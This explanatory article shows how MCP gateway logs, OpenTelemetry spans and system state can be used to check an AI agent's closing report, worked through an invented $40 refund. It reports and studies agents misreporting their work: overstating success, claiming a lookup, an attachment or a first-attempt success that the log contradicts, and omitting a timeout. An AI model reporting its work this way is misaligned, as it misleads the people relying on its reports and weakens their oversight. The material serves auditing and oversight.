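# Tool-call gateway logs as evidence between an AI agent's report and the state of the system

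## What three records exist of an agent's work?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and making tool calls to carry out a task. A tool call is a request to run a named tool with given arguments, such as searching the web for a phrase, changing a line in a file or paying someone. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" only for systems that work out for themselves how to do the task. A chatbot may also have tools, but mostly uses them to answer a particular request. The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, the harness (many authors write "scaffold"), passes on its tool calls and returns the responses to the model.

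People who give work to an agent seldom watch every step. Instead, they read its self-report, the message it writes at the end. Anyone checking that report can compare it with a log of the tool calls and their responses, or with the files, databases and outside services that the agent was supposed to change. These three records come from different sources and are created at different times, so they can disagree even when nobody has tampered with them.

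### One tool call, there and back

Take an invented case. An online shop asks its support agent to refund $40 on order 1042 and email the customer. The agent reaches its refund tool and its email tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools over MCP and carries out the calls. Between the agent and its MCP servers the shop has placed a gateway, a proxy through which the tool calls pass and which keeps a log of them. The refund then goes like this:

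1. The model picks the refund tool and writes the arguments: order 1042, $40.
2. The harness turns that choice into a request containing the tool's name and the arguments, and sends it.
3. The gateway records the request and forwards it to the MCP server.
4. The MCP server calls the payment company's API, the interface through which other programs use the company's service.
5. The payment company creates a refund record in its own database and returns the record's current status.
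6. The MCP server puts that status into a response. The gateway records the response and forwards it, and the harness adds it to the text that the model reads next.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, defines the message format for steps 2 and 6. A response contains whatever content the server sends back, often a line of text, and an error marker. It need not include proof that the work is finished. In the refund case it could not, because the payment company still has to submit the refund to the customer's bank, which may take days to process it. The shop cares about the $40 reaching the customer's account, which happens after step 6, if at all.

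Besides using a gateway, developers can record the call by adding tracing code to the harness or the MCP server, usually following OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing software. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a span has a name, a start and end time, attributes that describe the operation, and the identifier of a parent span, so the refund call can appear as part of the whole support task. A span also has a status, and the default value, "Unset", means that the operation completed without an error. A span around the refund call would normally end at step 6 with that status, because it covers only the call, which completed without an error.

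### The self-report, the log and the system state

The agent closes the task with the message "Refunded $40 and emailed the customer." In the gateway log, the response to the refund call is "pending" and the response to the email call is "queued". Later, the payment company's record of the refund changes to "failed", and the mail company records that the email bounced.

| Record | Refund | Email |
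|---|---|---|
| Self-report | "Refunded $40" | "emailed the customer" |
| Gateway log | pending | queued |
| System state, checked later | failed | bounced |

Real services can accept a request before completing it, and the request can still fail. *The Refund object*, from the payment company Stripe, lists a refund's possible statuses as pending, requires_action, succeeded, failed and canceled. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* explains that if the shop's balance with Stripe is too small, a card refund stays pending until the balance is sufficient. If the customer's bank account has closed or there is a problem with the card, the bank can return the money, which can take up to 30 days. Stripe then marks the refund as failed and notifies the shop, which has to find another way to pay the customer. Email has the same gap on a shorter timescale. When the mail company Mailgun accepts a message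 through its API, a success response reads "Queued. Thank you." Mailgun's *event types* defines "accepted" as meaning that Mailgun has queued the message, and "delivered" as meaning that the recipient's mail server has taken it.

The gateway copied both responses correctly, and both were accurate when the services sent them. The agent went too far when it reported the job as done, because the refund was still "pending", and a careful reader could have caught that from the log. But the log could not have shown that the refund failed, because it had not failed yet. Only the payment and mail systems show that the customer has neither the money nor the message.

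The model writes the **self-report**, usually last, from whatever text the harness has given it. The report can be wrong about which actions the agent took, what those actions returned, or whether the result does what the user wanted. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and compared 435 work reports with the conversation and tool records that preceded them. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%).

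In that study, "unfaithful" covers claims that the records contradict and claims that go further than the records support. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, so 37.24% is not the share of reports containing a falsehood. The refund message would count as unfaithful in either sense. To sort the errors into types, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded. Of these, 69.3% overstated the success of the task, as the refund message did. In one case, an agent repairing a database with missing tables added code to create them and told the user that the tables would now exist, although it had no grounds for saying that the edit worked. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's routine discarded every database command it was supposed to run.

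A self-report can also mislead by omission. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) found that coding agents supplied 93.6% of the tested details about a task when asked directly, but a reader could recover only 52.0% from their accumulated reports. Supervisors can therefore learn more by asking, but they have to know what to ask about, and a report that omits a workaround gives them no hint to ask about it.

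The gateway, or tracing code in the harness or server, writes a log entry for each request and response as it passes through. The model does not write these entries, which is the main reason to trust them over its closing message. If the agent says it sent an email but the log of a working gateway contains no email call, the agent did not send one by that route. The log does not show whether the content of a response is true. If the refund tool returns "success" without having done anything, the gateway will accurately record that false response.

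Logs can also fail to show whose instructions a call carried out. Suppose two members of the shop's staff each ask the same agent to make a refund on the same afternoon, and the log records two refund calls from one agent account. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove a general version of this problem. They use "delegation" for the lasting authority that a person or service gives an agent to act on their behalf. If nothing in the logged events encodes the delegation, the same log is consistent with at least two ways of assigning events to delegations. Grouping calls by session doesn't solve this, because retries can spread one delegation over several sessions and an agent may start other agents with their own sessions. They propose a gateway that attaches a delegation identifier to each call as it happens. They say explicitly that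 this establishes who authorised the call but not whether anyone intended it. An action that an attacker tricked the agent into taking would carry the same identifier as the other calls under that delegation.

The payment company, the mail company and the shop's own database each hold part of the **system state**, which keeps changing long after the agent has stopped. People who test agents already grade them by this state. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a run from its outcome, which it defines as the final state of the environment. An agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. The guide also cites WebArena, a set of test tasks for agents that use a web browser, where grading includes checking that an order exists, not just that a confirmation page appeared.

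System state can still mislead someone who checks it too early or assumes its labels mean more than they do. An hour after the agent finished, the $40 refund was still "pending", the same status as in the log. For payment methods where Stripe must first collect the customer's bank details, "succeeded" means only that the money should arrive, and the refund goes back to "requires_action" if the bank returns the funds. Similarly, "delivered" means that an email has reached a mail server, not that a person has seen it.

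The state of a system also doesn't necessarily show who changed it. If order 1042 has a completed $40 refund, the agent may have issued it, or a colleague may have issued it by hand from the payment company's website. So it makes sense to keep the log even where the system is easy to check. The example refund test in the Anthropic guide uses both. One check requires that the refund has the status "processed", and another requires that the agent called the refund tool with an amount of at most $100.

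### Recording inside the harness or at a boundary

A log's value as evidence depends partly on where it is recorded. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys 90 studies of agent logs published between 2024 and August 2026 and distinguishes two ways of capturing what an agent does. Integrated instrumentation uses code inside the agent's own software, such as a wrapper around each function that records its arguments and result. Boundary interception records from outside, at a point the agent's traffic has to cross, such as a gateway. Spans from the harness are a form of integrated instrumentation, and gateway logs are a form of boundary interception.

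Code inside the harness has access to the context of a call: which step of the task it served, what the model had just read, and sometimes the model's written plan. But the code depends on one framework. A team that replaces its harness has to redo the instrumentation, and an agent run without the recording code leaves no spans. A gateway needs no changes inside the agent and can cover agents built by different teams, as long as their calls go through it. However, it has less context. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is designed so that the full conversation stays with the application that runs the agent, and servers receive only the information they need. A gateway in front of those servers records a request for a $40 refund on order 1042, but the customer complaint that led to the request may never pass through it.

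Most of the logging systems that Wang and colleagues compared record from inside the agent. They name four that intercept at a boundary, including Mishra and Sharad's delegation gateway, and only two of the four combine outside observation with the agent's internal context. AgentSight, also one of the four, works at a lower level than any gateway, attaching probes to the operating system to pick up the agent's messages to its model and some effects on the machine. That would help with an agent that edits local files, but not with order 1042, where the effect takes place on the computers of a payment company and a bank.

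In their survey, Wang and colleagues found that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence, and that sufficiency depends on the question someone wants to answer, not on the log's size or number of fields. The gaps they describe are mostly missing links between agents and components, missing reasons for an action and missing permissions. They add that later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence that nobody captured at the time. They propose working out the smallest set of records that can answer each kind of question, for instance by withholding one type of record at a time and seeing which conclusions fail.

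The same reasoning applies to effects, perhaps with more force. Two fields of one log entry are enough to check whether the agent requested a refund of the right amount on the right order. But even if the gateway stored the entire exchange, its log would not show whether the customer got the money back, because that depends on what the bank did afterward.

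## What does an MCP gateway record about each tool call?

An MCP gateway can record the agent's request, the tool's response and the credentials sent with the request, since all three pass through it. The MCP specification defines the format of the two messages, but whoever builds or runs the gateway decides what to log. Products differ so much that two gateways' logs of the same $40 refund could have little in common except the name of the tool.

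### The request and the response

Model Context Protocol (2026) requires every message to follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention for sending requests and replies as JSON, a text format in which values have labels. When the shop's agent decides to refund order 1042, its harness sends something like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_refund",
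    "arguments": { "order": "1042", "amount_usd": 40 }
  }
}
```

The `method` is the kind of request, here a tool call. The `name` identifies the tool, and the `arguments` are the values the model chose. The `id` lets the client (the harness, in this case) match the response to the request. Another client might use 7 as an `id` at the same moment, so to identify each call in its log, a gateway has to add its own identifier.

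The MCP server replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Refund re_881 created, status pending." }
    ],
    "structuredContent": { "refund": "re_881", "status": "pending" },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The `content` list can hold text, images, audio or links to files. `structuredContent` is for data that a program can check field by field. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a server sending structured data also send the same data as text, but in one of its examples the text is a one-sentence summary instead. The protocol's maintainers acknowledged in August 2026 that a server developer can't tell which form a given client will show to the model.

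This matters for judging the agent's report. Suppose the text had been "Refund issued" while the structured data had the status "pending". An agent that saw only the text would have some excuse for writing "Refunded $40", but a log that kept only the structured data would make the agent look careless. The maintainers plan to redesign the result format. The current version of the specification is dated July 28, 2026, and the latest roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026) sets March 30, 2027 as the target for the next one.

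If the agent asks for a tool that does not exist, the reply contains no `result` at all, only an `error` object with a code. But if the request is well formed and the tool cannot do the job, the server normally returns a valid result with `isError` set to true. If the customer had paid only $35, the reply might be:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
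    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Order 1042: only $35 was paid." }
    ],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

The specification treats failed API calls, invalid values and broken business rules this way so that the model can read the explanation and try again, perhaps with a smaller amount. In November 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) clarified that invalid inputs also belong in this category. Someone who searches the log only for protocol errors will therefore miss the rejected refund. Searching for the value "complete" doesn't help either, since it appears in the replies about both the pending and the rejected refund and means that the server needs no further input to answer the call.

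The flag is also optional. A result without `isError` counts as a success, according to the official Java library's documentation (Model Context Protocol, *Record Class McpSchema.CallToolResult*). If a developer catches an error and puts its text in the response but forgets to set the flag, the tool reports success when it fails.

### What the July 2026 version changed

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the differences from the November 2025 version, several of which affect how to read a log. One is the new `resultType` field. Besides "complete", it can have the value "input_required", which means the tool needs more input before it can proceed. If the refund tool needs a person to confirm the $40, the server returns "input_required" with its question, and the client repeats the call with the answer and a new `id`. The log then contains two requests to refund $40 on order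 1042, although the shop wanted only one refund.

A broken connection can leave a similar pair of entries. Previously, a client could reconnect and collect a missed response. Under the July version that response is lost, and the client has to send the call again as a new request with a new `id`. In this case the first attempt may have issued a refund before the connection broke. Of the two kinds of repeated call, only the one that answers a question has an `inputResponses` field next to its arguments, so a reader can tell the two pairs apart in a log of complete requests but not in one that keeps only the tool name and arguments.

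The July version also removed protocol-level sessions, along with the session identifier that older clients sent with each call. Each request carries the protocol version and normally the name of the client software, but the client writes that name itself, so it doesn't prove the client's identity. To group the refund and the email as parts of one support task, a gateway needs some other link, such as an OpenTelemetry trace identifier.

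Requests to remote servers now repeat the method and the tool name in HTTP headers, the labelled lines before the body of a web request. Gateways can use these headers to route and authorise calls without parsing the body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway that read only these headers could record that the agent had called `create_refund`, but not for which order or how much. Server developers can also have selected arguments copied into headers, though the specification advises against this for sensitive ones.

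Some tools take too long to answer in one exchange. For these, an official extension called Tasks lets the server return a handle that identifies the unfinished work. The client uses the handle to ask about progress later, and the outcome arrives in reply to a `tasks/get` request. A gateway that logged only `tools/call` messages would record the handle but not the outcome.

### From authentication to storage

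The refund call would typically begin with authentication, in which the gateway checks the caller's credential, though the steps and their order vary between gateways. MCP Gateway Registry's *Audit Logging* says that one open-source gateway records the caller's username, login method, groups and permissions, along with the last six characters of the credential. The log leaves out the full credential, which anyone reading the log could otherwise use.

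Next, the gateway checks its policy to decide whether the caller may use the tool. *MCP Gateway*, from Snapchat's parent company Snap, describes a system in which a registered agent starts with read-only permissions. The agent's team and the tool's owner must both approve giving the agent a destructive tool. Snap records denied calls as well as permitted ones. A denial is unusually good evidence that a call had no effect, because the gateway stopped the call before it reached the tool.

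The gateway forwards a permitted call to the MCP server and may alter the response before passing it to the agent. Uber's gateway, which covers more than 800 MCP servers and 5,000 tools, redacts sensitive data and filters responses, according to InfoQ's *Uber Builds MCP Gateway to Govern Access to 800+ Servers* (2026). The response the agent reads can therefore differ from the one the server sent. If a filter had removed the word "pending" from the refund response, an investigator who saw only the original could conclude that the agent ignored a warning it never received. Investigators therefore need to know which version the log holds.

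Redaction also applies to the log itself, and it can remove useful evidence while leaving private data in place. Zscaler's *Tool-Call Audit Logging* describes how the security company's own MCP server hides the value of any argument whose name contains "password", "secret", "token", "key" or "credential". Zscaler accepts that this will sometimes hide too much. For example, the rule would hide the value of an argument named `idempotency_key`, which payment systems use to recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. An investigator would want that value when two refund calls appear in the log. But the rule would leave a customer's card number readable if it was typed into an argument called `note`.

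MCP Gateway Registry writes its log entries after it has sent the response, so a failed write doesn't affect the call. The gateway issues a warning and carries on, which is reasonable for a shop that doesn't want refunds to stop whenever the log database is down. Cancelled requests may also be missing from the log. If the log contains no email call, someone would have to check the warnings for failed writes before treating that as proof that the agent sent no email through the gateway.

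### What different products keep

In the refund example, the shop's gateway stores the tool's response, so a reader could find the word "pending" in the log. The documentation for four real products describes logging much less. Three of the products are gateways. Boomi's and Aptible's are commercial and are described in *MCP Gateway audit logs* and *Audit Logging*, while MCP Gateway Registry is open source. The fourth is Zscaler's MCP server, which generates its log with code wrapped around every tool.

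| Product | Arguments | Response | Caller | Logging by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boomi | Stored in full | Not listed | Optional tag | On, kept 14 days |
| Aptible | Stored encrypted, readable in the dashboard | Not listed | Client software | On, no period given |
| Zscaler | Stored with some values redacted | Summary only | Not listed | Off |
| MCP Gateway Registry | Not listed | Status, duration and any error | Username, groups and permissions | On, kept 7 days |

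The shop could confirm from Boomi's log that the agent requested a $40 refund on order 1042, but not what the tool returned. MCP Gateway Registry would show who called the refund tool and whether the gateway classed the call as a success, but not the order or the amount. Its documentation doesn't explain how it classes a result with `isError` set to true, so anyone relying on that status would need to check.

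Zscaler deliberately never logs a full response. For a tool that returns a list, its server records the number of items, and for a single value it records "ok". If the shop's refund server logged in the same style, the entry would probably read:

```
[TOOL CALL] create_refund | args: {order: "1042", amount_usd: 40}
[TOOL OK] create_refund | 342ms | ok
```

The refund was pending, but a reader of these two lines would probably take the agent's "Refunded $40" to be correct.

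If the bank takes the full 30 days to return the failed refund, Boomi's gateway and MCP Gateway Registry will both have deleted their records of the call under their default settings. Operators can extend both retention periods, but they have to do so before the refund fails.

So a claim that a gateway keeps "exact arguments and responses" is about one product with particular settings, and none of these four products is documented as keeping a complete copy of both. There are good reasons to keep less. *Auditing and Logging MCP Server Activity for Compliance*, by AuthZed, a company that sells permission-checking software, gives the example of an agent that summarises support tickets. One ticket contains a credit card number, and a gateway that stores everything copies the number into the central log. AuthZed would rather record the permission decision before the tool runs: who asked, for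 what, and whether the system allowed it.

That record would help an auditor check whether the agent had the authority to issue refunds. It would be of little use for checking the agent's closing message, because an agent with permission to refund $40 may have completed the refund, tried and failed, or never attempted it. The shop could instead store only the refund identifier and status from each response, which would preserve the word "pending" and let staff look up the refund later.

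### Whose name is on the call

Snap's gateway covers more than 60 MCP servers and over 1,100 tools. In the week ending October 11, 2026, employees and Casper, an agent that works on their behalf, made about 1.6 million tool calls through it. Automated programs with their own accounts make several million more each week. The record has to identify who was behind each call, because nobody could remember that at this volume.

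Early tests at Snap showed how easily the identity of the person behind a tool call gets lost. One MCP server worked on an engineer's own machine, but when the team connected it to a central gateway, the service behind it rejected the call. That service's logs listed the MCP server's service account (a login that belongs to a program) as the caller, not the engineer. In another test, an agent proposed a code change for an engineer on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the change appeared under the name of the agent's GitHub app.

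This happened because Snap's internal services identified only the program that called them directly. If service A calls B and B calls C, C receives B's identity but not A's. An agent adds another link to the chain, so the record doesn't identify the person who asked for the work.

Snap's remedy is the Agent Attestation Token, a signed-in identity that travels with the call. The token names both the original requester and the agent making the call. Only a few trusted services can obtain a token that names someone else as the requester, and they must verify that person's identity. For a request that starts in Slack, for example, the service verifies Slack's signature on the message and looks up the sender. The gateway then attributes the call to the requester, and for restricted tools it checks the permissions of both the requester and the agent. Snap's own MCP servers pass the token on, so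 the internal services behind them can also identify the requester.

When Casper uses a third-party tool, Snap adds the employee's credentials and calls the outside company's API as that employee, so the outside company's records may show the employee's name but not the agent's. Auth0, which sells login software, says that when an agent uses a person's stored access to Salesforce, the audit trail can look like normal use by that person. In such cases, the gateway log may be the only record that shows both names.

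MCP doesn't provide these records itself. Its specification recommends but doesn't require that clients log tool use for audit purposes, and it has no rule about how long to keep the log or whether to name the person behind a call. AuthZed concludes that the protocol produces no lasting record of which human triggered a tool. Duraphe makes a related argument in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, an analysis published on September 30, 2026 by the IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals. Duraphe welcomes the July release's support for managing agents' access centrally, through the identity systems companies already use for staff. But MCP still lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging, and Duraphe warns that most companies assume they could find out what an agent did and who authorised it until an incident makes them look.

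The criticism is a fair warning to buyers, but perhaps a little hard on the protocol. HTTP does not require web servers to keep logs, yet companies have long kept them. The July version documents how to pass trace identifiers along with a call. In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers listed audit trails and gateway behaviour among the problems companies run into, and said they expected most of the solutions to be optional extensions. They have since made agent identity a priority, because MCP's authorisation is still designed for a person with a browser who can approve access, and the shop's refund agent may be working when nobody is there to do that.

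## What do OpenTelemetry's conventions record, and what do they leave out by default?

With OpenTelemetry's default settings, tracing code records that the agent called the refund tool, when, how long the call took and whether it ended in an error. It leaves out the order number, the amount and the tool's response.

### Traces, parents and agreed names

A trace is the set of spans that belong to one piece of work. Every span except the topmost one names a parent, so together they form a tree. If the shop's harness and its MCP server both contain tracing code, the refund task might produce this:

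```
invoke_agent support-agent
├── chat model-x                        model chooses the refund tool
├── execute_tool create_refund
│   └── tools/call create_refund        MCP client span (harness)
│       └── tools/call create_refund    MCP server span
├── chat model-x                        model chooses the email tool
├── execute_tool send_email
│   └── ...
└── chat model-x                        model writes its closing message
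```

OpenTelemetry lets developers give spans and attributes any names they like. One harness could store the tool's name under `tool` and another under `function_name`, and a search for refund calls would have to cover both. A semantic convention is an agreed list of names and meanings that prevents this. It also gives each attribute a requirement level, from "Required" down to "Opt-In". Tracing code should leave out an "Opt-In" attribute unless the user asks for it.

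Tool calls are recorded under a convention only if someone has set up the tracing. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, points out that automatic tracing for Node.js programs picks up web requests and database queries but not MCP tool calls, so developers have to add spans for those calls themselves. FastMCP, a Python library for building MCP servers, has tracing code built in and switched on, but it produces no spans until someone also configures the OpenTelemetry software that collects and exports them. A missing refund span may therefore only mean that nobody finished setting up the tracing.

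### The refund call as a span

The harness's record of a tool call is the `execute_tool` span. The April 2026 text of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists eight attributes for it. For the $40 refund they might look like this:

| Attribute | Requirement level | Default settings | Content capture on |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Required | `execute_tool` | `execute_tool` |
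| `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended | `create_refund` | `create_refund` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Recommended if available | `call_58` | `call_58` |
| `gen_ai.tool.description` | Recommended if available | `Refund an order` | `Refund an order` |
| `gen_ai.tool.type` | Recommended if available | `function` | `function` |
| `error.type` | Required if the call ended in an error | Absent | Absent |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Opt-In | Absent | `{"order": "1042", "amount_usd": 40}` |
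| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-In | Absent | `{"refund": "re_881", "status": "pending"}` |

Both versions also have a span name, start and end times, a parent and the status "Unset".

A span can therefore follow the convention without containing the arguments or the result. By default, the span for a $40 refund on order 1042 looks the same as the span for a $400 refund on another order. This default is reasonable, since OpenTelemetry warns that both attributes may contain sensitive information and notes that large content is expensive to store and may fall under privacy rules.

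The call identifier links the span to the model's request for the tool and is different from the `id` of 7 in the MCP message. The tool type can be "function", for a tool that the client runs with arguments from the model; "extension", for one that calls outside APIs from the agent's side; or "datastore", for one that gives access to data. The refund tool could arguably be a function or an extension, and neither label shows whether a tool can change anything.

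Even with content capture on, the convention defines the result attribute only for cases where "execution was successful". The pending refund qualifies because the tool returned normally. But suppose the customer had paid only $35 and the tool had refused the refund. The convention would then call for an error type, but the result attribute wouldn't cover the tool's explanation. Some software keeps the explanation elsewhere. If a tool raises an error, FastMCP puts the message in the span's status description. The monitoring company Datadog gives developers sample code that copies the message into a separate tag.

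### No attribute for the effect

None of the eight attributes describes a change in system state. The same is true of the four MCP attributes in OpenTelemetry's *MCP* list from June 2026: the method, the protocol version, the session identifier and the address of a resource. (A resource, in MCP, is a piece of data that a server offers for reading, such as a file or a database schema.)

The closest match is the method attribute's value `notifications/resources/updated`, which marks a server message announcing that a resource has changed. If the span for that message included the resource's address, it could show that a particular file had changed. It would have no standard attribute for the old or new contents, or for the call that caused the change. The refund tool would send such a message only if its developer had made refunds available as resources and the client had asked for updates.

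OpenTelemetry also has attributes for evaluations, such as a score or a label like "pass" or "fail". The shop could check the refund a week later and record the result there, but somebody would have to build the check. Developers can also add their own attributes, such as the refund identifier.

### What the model had read

Content capture can also apply to `chat` spans, which cover calls to the model. Their Opt-In attributes hold the model's input and output messages. The input includes earlier tool calls and their responses, so the `chat` span after the refund would contain the response in the form the harness passed to the model.

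The messages recorded in `chat` spans help when the response in the gateway log may differ from the one the model read. If the `chat` span shows that the model read "status pending" and the agent reported a completed refund, the error is the agent's. If "pending" is missing from the span, the gateway or the harness may be at fault. The last `chat` span would also contain the agent's closing message, so a reader could compare the self-report with the responses in a single trace.

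OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a walkthrough from May 2026, uses the coding assistant VS Code Copilot as an example. One setting turns tracing on, and a separate one, `captureContent`, adds the full prompts, tool arguments and tool results. Without the second setting, the trace contains only details such as model names, token counts and durations. A team that turns on only tracing could see a tree of tool calls and easily assume that the arguments and results were saved too.

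### Joining the harness's record to the server's

The harness and the MCP server are separate programs, often on different machines, and each produces its own spans. To connect them, the harness includes a `traceparent` value in the request's `_meta` field, which holds information about the message:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_refund",
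    "arguments": { "order": "1042", "amount_usd": 40 },
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-5c1e9a7b3d2f48609b7ae4c1d0f38275-8a3f1c5e7b9d2046-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The value contains the format version, the trace identifier, the client span's identifier and a flag. The flag `01` here means the harness is keeping this trace. The server reads the value, gives its own span the same trace identifier and names the client span as its parent.

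Several libraries put `traceparent` in `_meta` before the Model Context Protocol made the practice official. Keys in `_meta` normally need a prefix based on a domain name, but the protocol exempts `traceparent` and two related keys because a library that added a prefix would break the link to software that looks for the plain name.

A gateway that stores complete requests also stores this value. Someone who finds the refund in the gateway log can then open the matching trace and see which task the call belonged to, even though MCP no longer has session identifiers. The link is only as reliable as the client, which writes the value and could write a wrong one.

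The trace also covers only the shop's own software. The server can add a child span for its request to the payment company, and FastMCP recommends custom spans for such outside calls. That span would show that the refund tool contacted the payment company, which the gateway log cannot show. But the payment company and the bank don't send their spans to the shop, so the trace doesn't record what they do next.

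The trace may also omit some of the server's work. When a FastMCP tool runs as a background task, the work normally gets a new trace linked to the original. Some viewers don't display such links prominently, so the refund trace could appear to end when the server accepted the task. FastMCP tools can also send log messages to the client through MCP, and these do not automatically become OpenTelemetry log records. If the refund tool sent "waiting for the bank" that way, the exported records would probably not include the message.

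A trace can also show one request twice if FastMCP and another tracing library both create spans for MCP requests. Two `tools/call create_refund` spans may be the client and server spans of one call, a duplicate from a second library, or two real calls. An investigator should check which program produced each span before concluding that the agent refunded the customer twice.

### Failed calls that looked successful

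Tracing code that checks only for exceptions or protocol errors will miss a failure that the tool reports through `isError`. The OpenTelemetry convention for MCP covers these failures by requiring tracing code to set `error.type` to `tool_error` whenever `isError` is true.

Datadog's tracing library for the Go language previously did not mark spans as errors when a tool reported failure through `isError`, so the rejected $40 refund would have looked like a call that worked. Datadog merged a correction by the developer jboolean (2025) on November 21, 2025.

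FastMCP had a different bug with much the same result. The contributor strawgate explained in *OTEL* that the client span closed before the library examined the response and raised an error, so the failure didn't appear in the span. FastMCP also never set `error.type` on either the client or the server span, and it recorded some exceptions twice on the server span. For a single failed refund, the harness's span could therefore show no error while the server's span showed the exception twice.

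FastMCP's *Changelog* lists a fix for "attribute compliance" in version 3.3.0, released on May 15, 2026, but does not mention the client span. According to the library's current documentation, server spans for failed tools now have an error status and the type `tool_error`. In older traces, a span with no error mark is weak evidence of success if the version of the tracing library in use could not detect this kind of failure.

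An error mark alone may not show whether a call had any effect. In FastMCP's usage statistics, `tool_error` covers calls to tools that don't exist, calls the user had no permission to make, and calls that failed while the tool was running. A refund call rejected before the tool ran moved no money, but one that failed partway through may have reached the payment company before the error.

### Sampling, truncation and outside storage

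Busy systems often keep only a sample of their traces, because storing every span is expensive. Suppose the shop keeps one trace in ten, chosen at random. If the agent did call the refund tool, there is a 90% chance that the trace was discarded, so a missing span is almost no evidence that the call didn't happen. A span is usually kept or dropped along with its parent, so the refund and email spans tend to disappear together.

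The sampling decision is often made at the start of a trace, before anyone knows whether a call will fail. Under the convention, tracing code for `execute_tool` spans is expected to supply only the operation name early enough to influence that decision. But the span's name normally includes the tool's name, so the shop could in principle write a rule that keeps every refund call. For an agent that moves money, it would be simpler to keep every trace.

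According to FastMCP, sampled traces can't reliably show how often each user calls a tool, so it offers separate counts that sampling doesn't affect. They record every tool call's duration and any failure, but not its arguments. For a background task, the counts include the submission but not a later failure. If a tool pauses to ask for confirmation, the client's follow-up counts as another request.

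A trace that survives may still be incomplete. OpenTelemetry allows tracing code to shorten long messages, and monitoring services may have their own size limits. If the refund tool returned a long description of the order with "status pending" at the end, shortening it could remove the only words that contradict the agent's report.

OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems with sensitive data or large volumes of data store the content elsewhere and keep only a reference on the span. The shop could then let engineers see the timings while restricting access to customers' messages. The code that uploads the content should run whether or not sampling keeps the trace, so a call's content may be kept even if its span is dropped. This code may also change the content before storing it, for instance to remove card numbers. The convention does not yet define a standard form for the reference.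 If the shop deletes the stored content sooner than the spans, the references will point to content that no longer exists.

### Conventions still in development

All of these rules may change. According to Greptime (2026), a database company that tracks the releases, version 1.38 of the conventions added the details of tool calls and version 1.39 added the MCP rules. Tracing code written for version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing its old format until the user chooses the new one, so two harnesses that follow OpenTelemetry can record the refund differently.

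OpenTelemetry has since moved its conventions for generative AI, including those for MCP, out of its main collection into a separate repository. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the repository's creation date as May 5, 2026. In June, the repository's front page showed no published releases. According to FastMCP's documentation, the MCP conventions are still in development and names may change.

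Such changes can disrupt an investigation. FastMCP used to store the MCP method under `rpc.method` and now stores it under `mcp.method.name`. If the shop upgraded the library without updating its saved search on `rpc.method`, the search would find the old refund calls but not the new ones.

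## Which claims in an agent's report can the log check?

A log with complete requests and responses can refute a false claim about which calls the agent made, what the tools returned, how many attempts the agent needed, or the order of those attempts. It also shows actions the report leaves out. Claims about outcomes are harder to check, because the log of a call ends with the tool's response.

### The refund report, claim by claim

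Suppose the first attempt to refund order 1042 times out and the agent tries again. The shop wants more detail than "Refunded $40 and emailed the customer", so the agent writes:

> I looked up order 1042. I refunded $40 on the first attempt, and the tool returned "succeeded". I emailed the customer with the receipt attached. The customer now has the money.

The gateway log contains three calls:

```
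10:02:11  create_refund  order 1042, $40            error: timed out
10:02:44  create_refund  order 1042, $40            re_881, pending
10:03:05  send_email     customer, no attachments   queued
```

| Claim | Kind of claim | What the log shows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I looked up order 1042" | Call made | No lookup | False, if the log covers every way to look up an order |
| "on the first attempt" | Number of attempts | Two refund calls | False |
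| "the tool returned 'succeeded'" | Value returned | A timeout, then "pending" | False, if the agent received the response in the log |
| "I emailed the customer" | Call made | One email call, "queued" | The agent did request the email |
| "with the receipt attached" | Content of a call | No attachment | False |
| "The customer now has the money" | Outcome | Nothing after "pending" | Not settled |

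The report also omits the timeout, although the customer could receive $80 if both refund requests took effect.

The log is of some use even for the last claim. It shows that the agent never looked up the refund after the "pending" response, so the agent had no grounds for saying that the customer had the money.

A reader can't check some claims from the logged calls and responses alone. To check "I followed the refund policy", for example, they would also need the policy as the agent received it. Similarly, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that judging whether an agent cheated on a test requires its full instructions and constraints as well as the steps it took.

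Outcome claims make up a large part of real reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' closing messages with their logged tool calls in 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat. Of the roughly 20,600 claims they extracted, 63% were claims that the agent had done something, 5% were claims that it had not done something, and 32% were about outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed". They point out that readers most need to check outcome claims, and that an action log is least able to confirm them directly.

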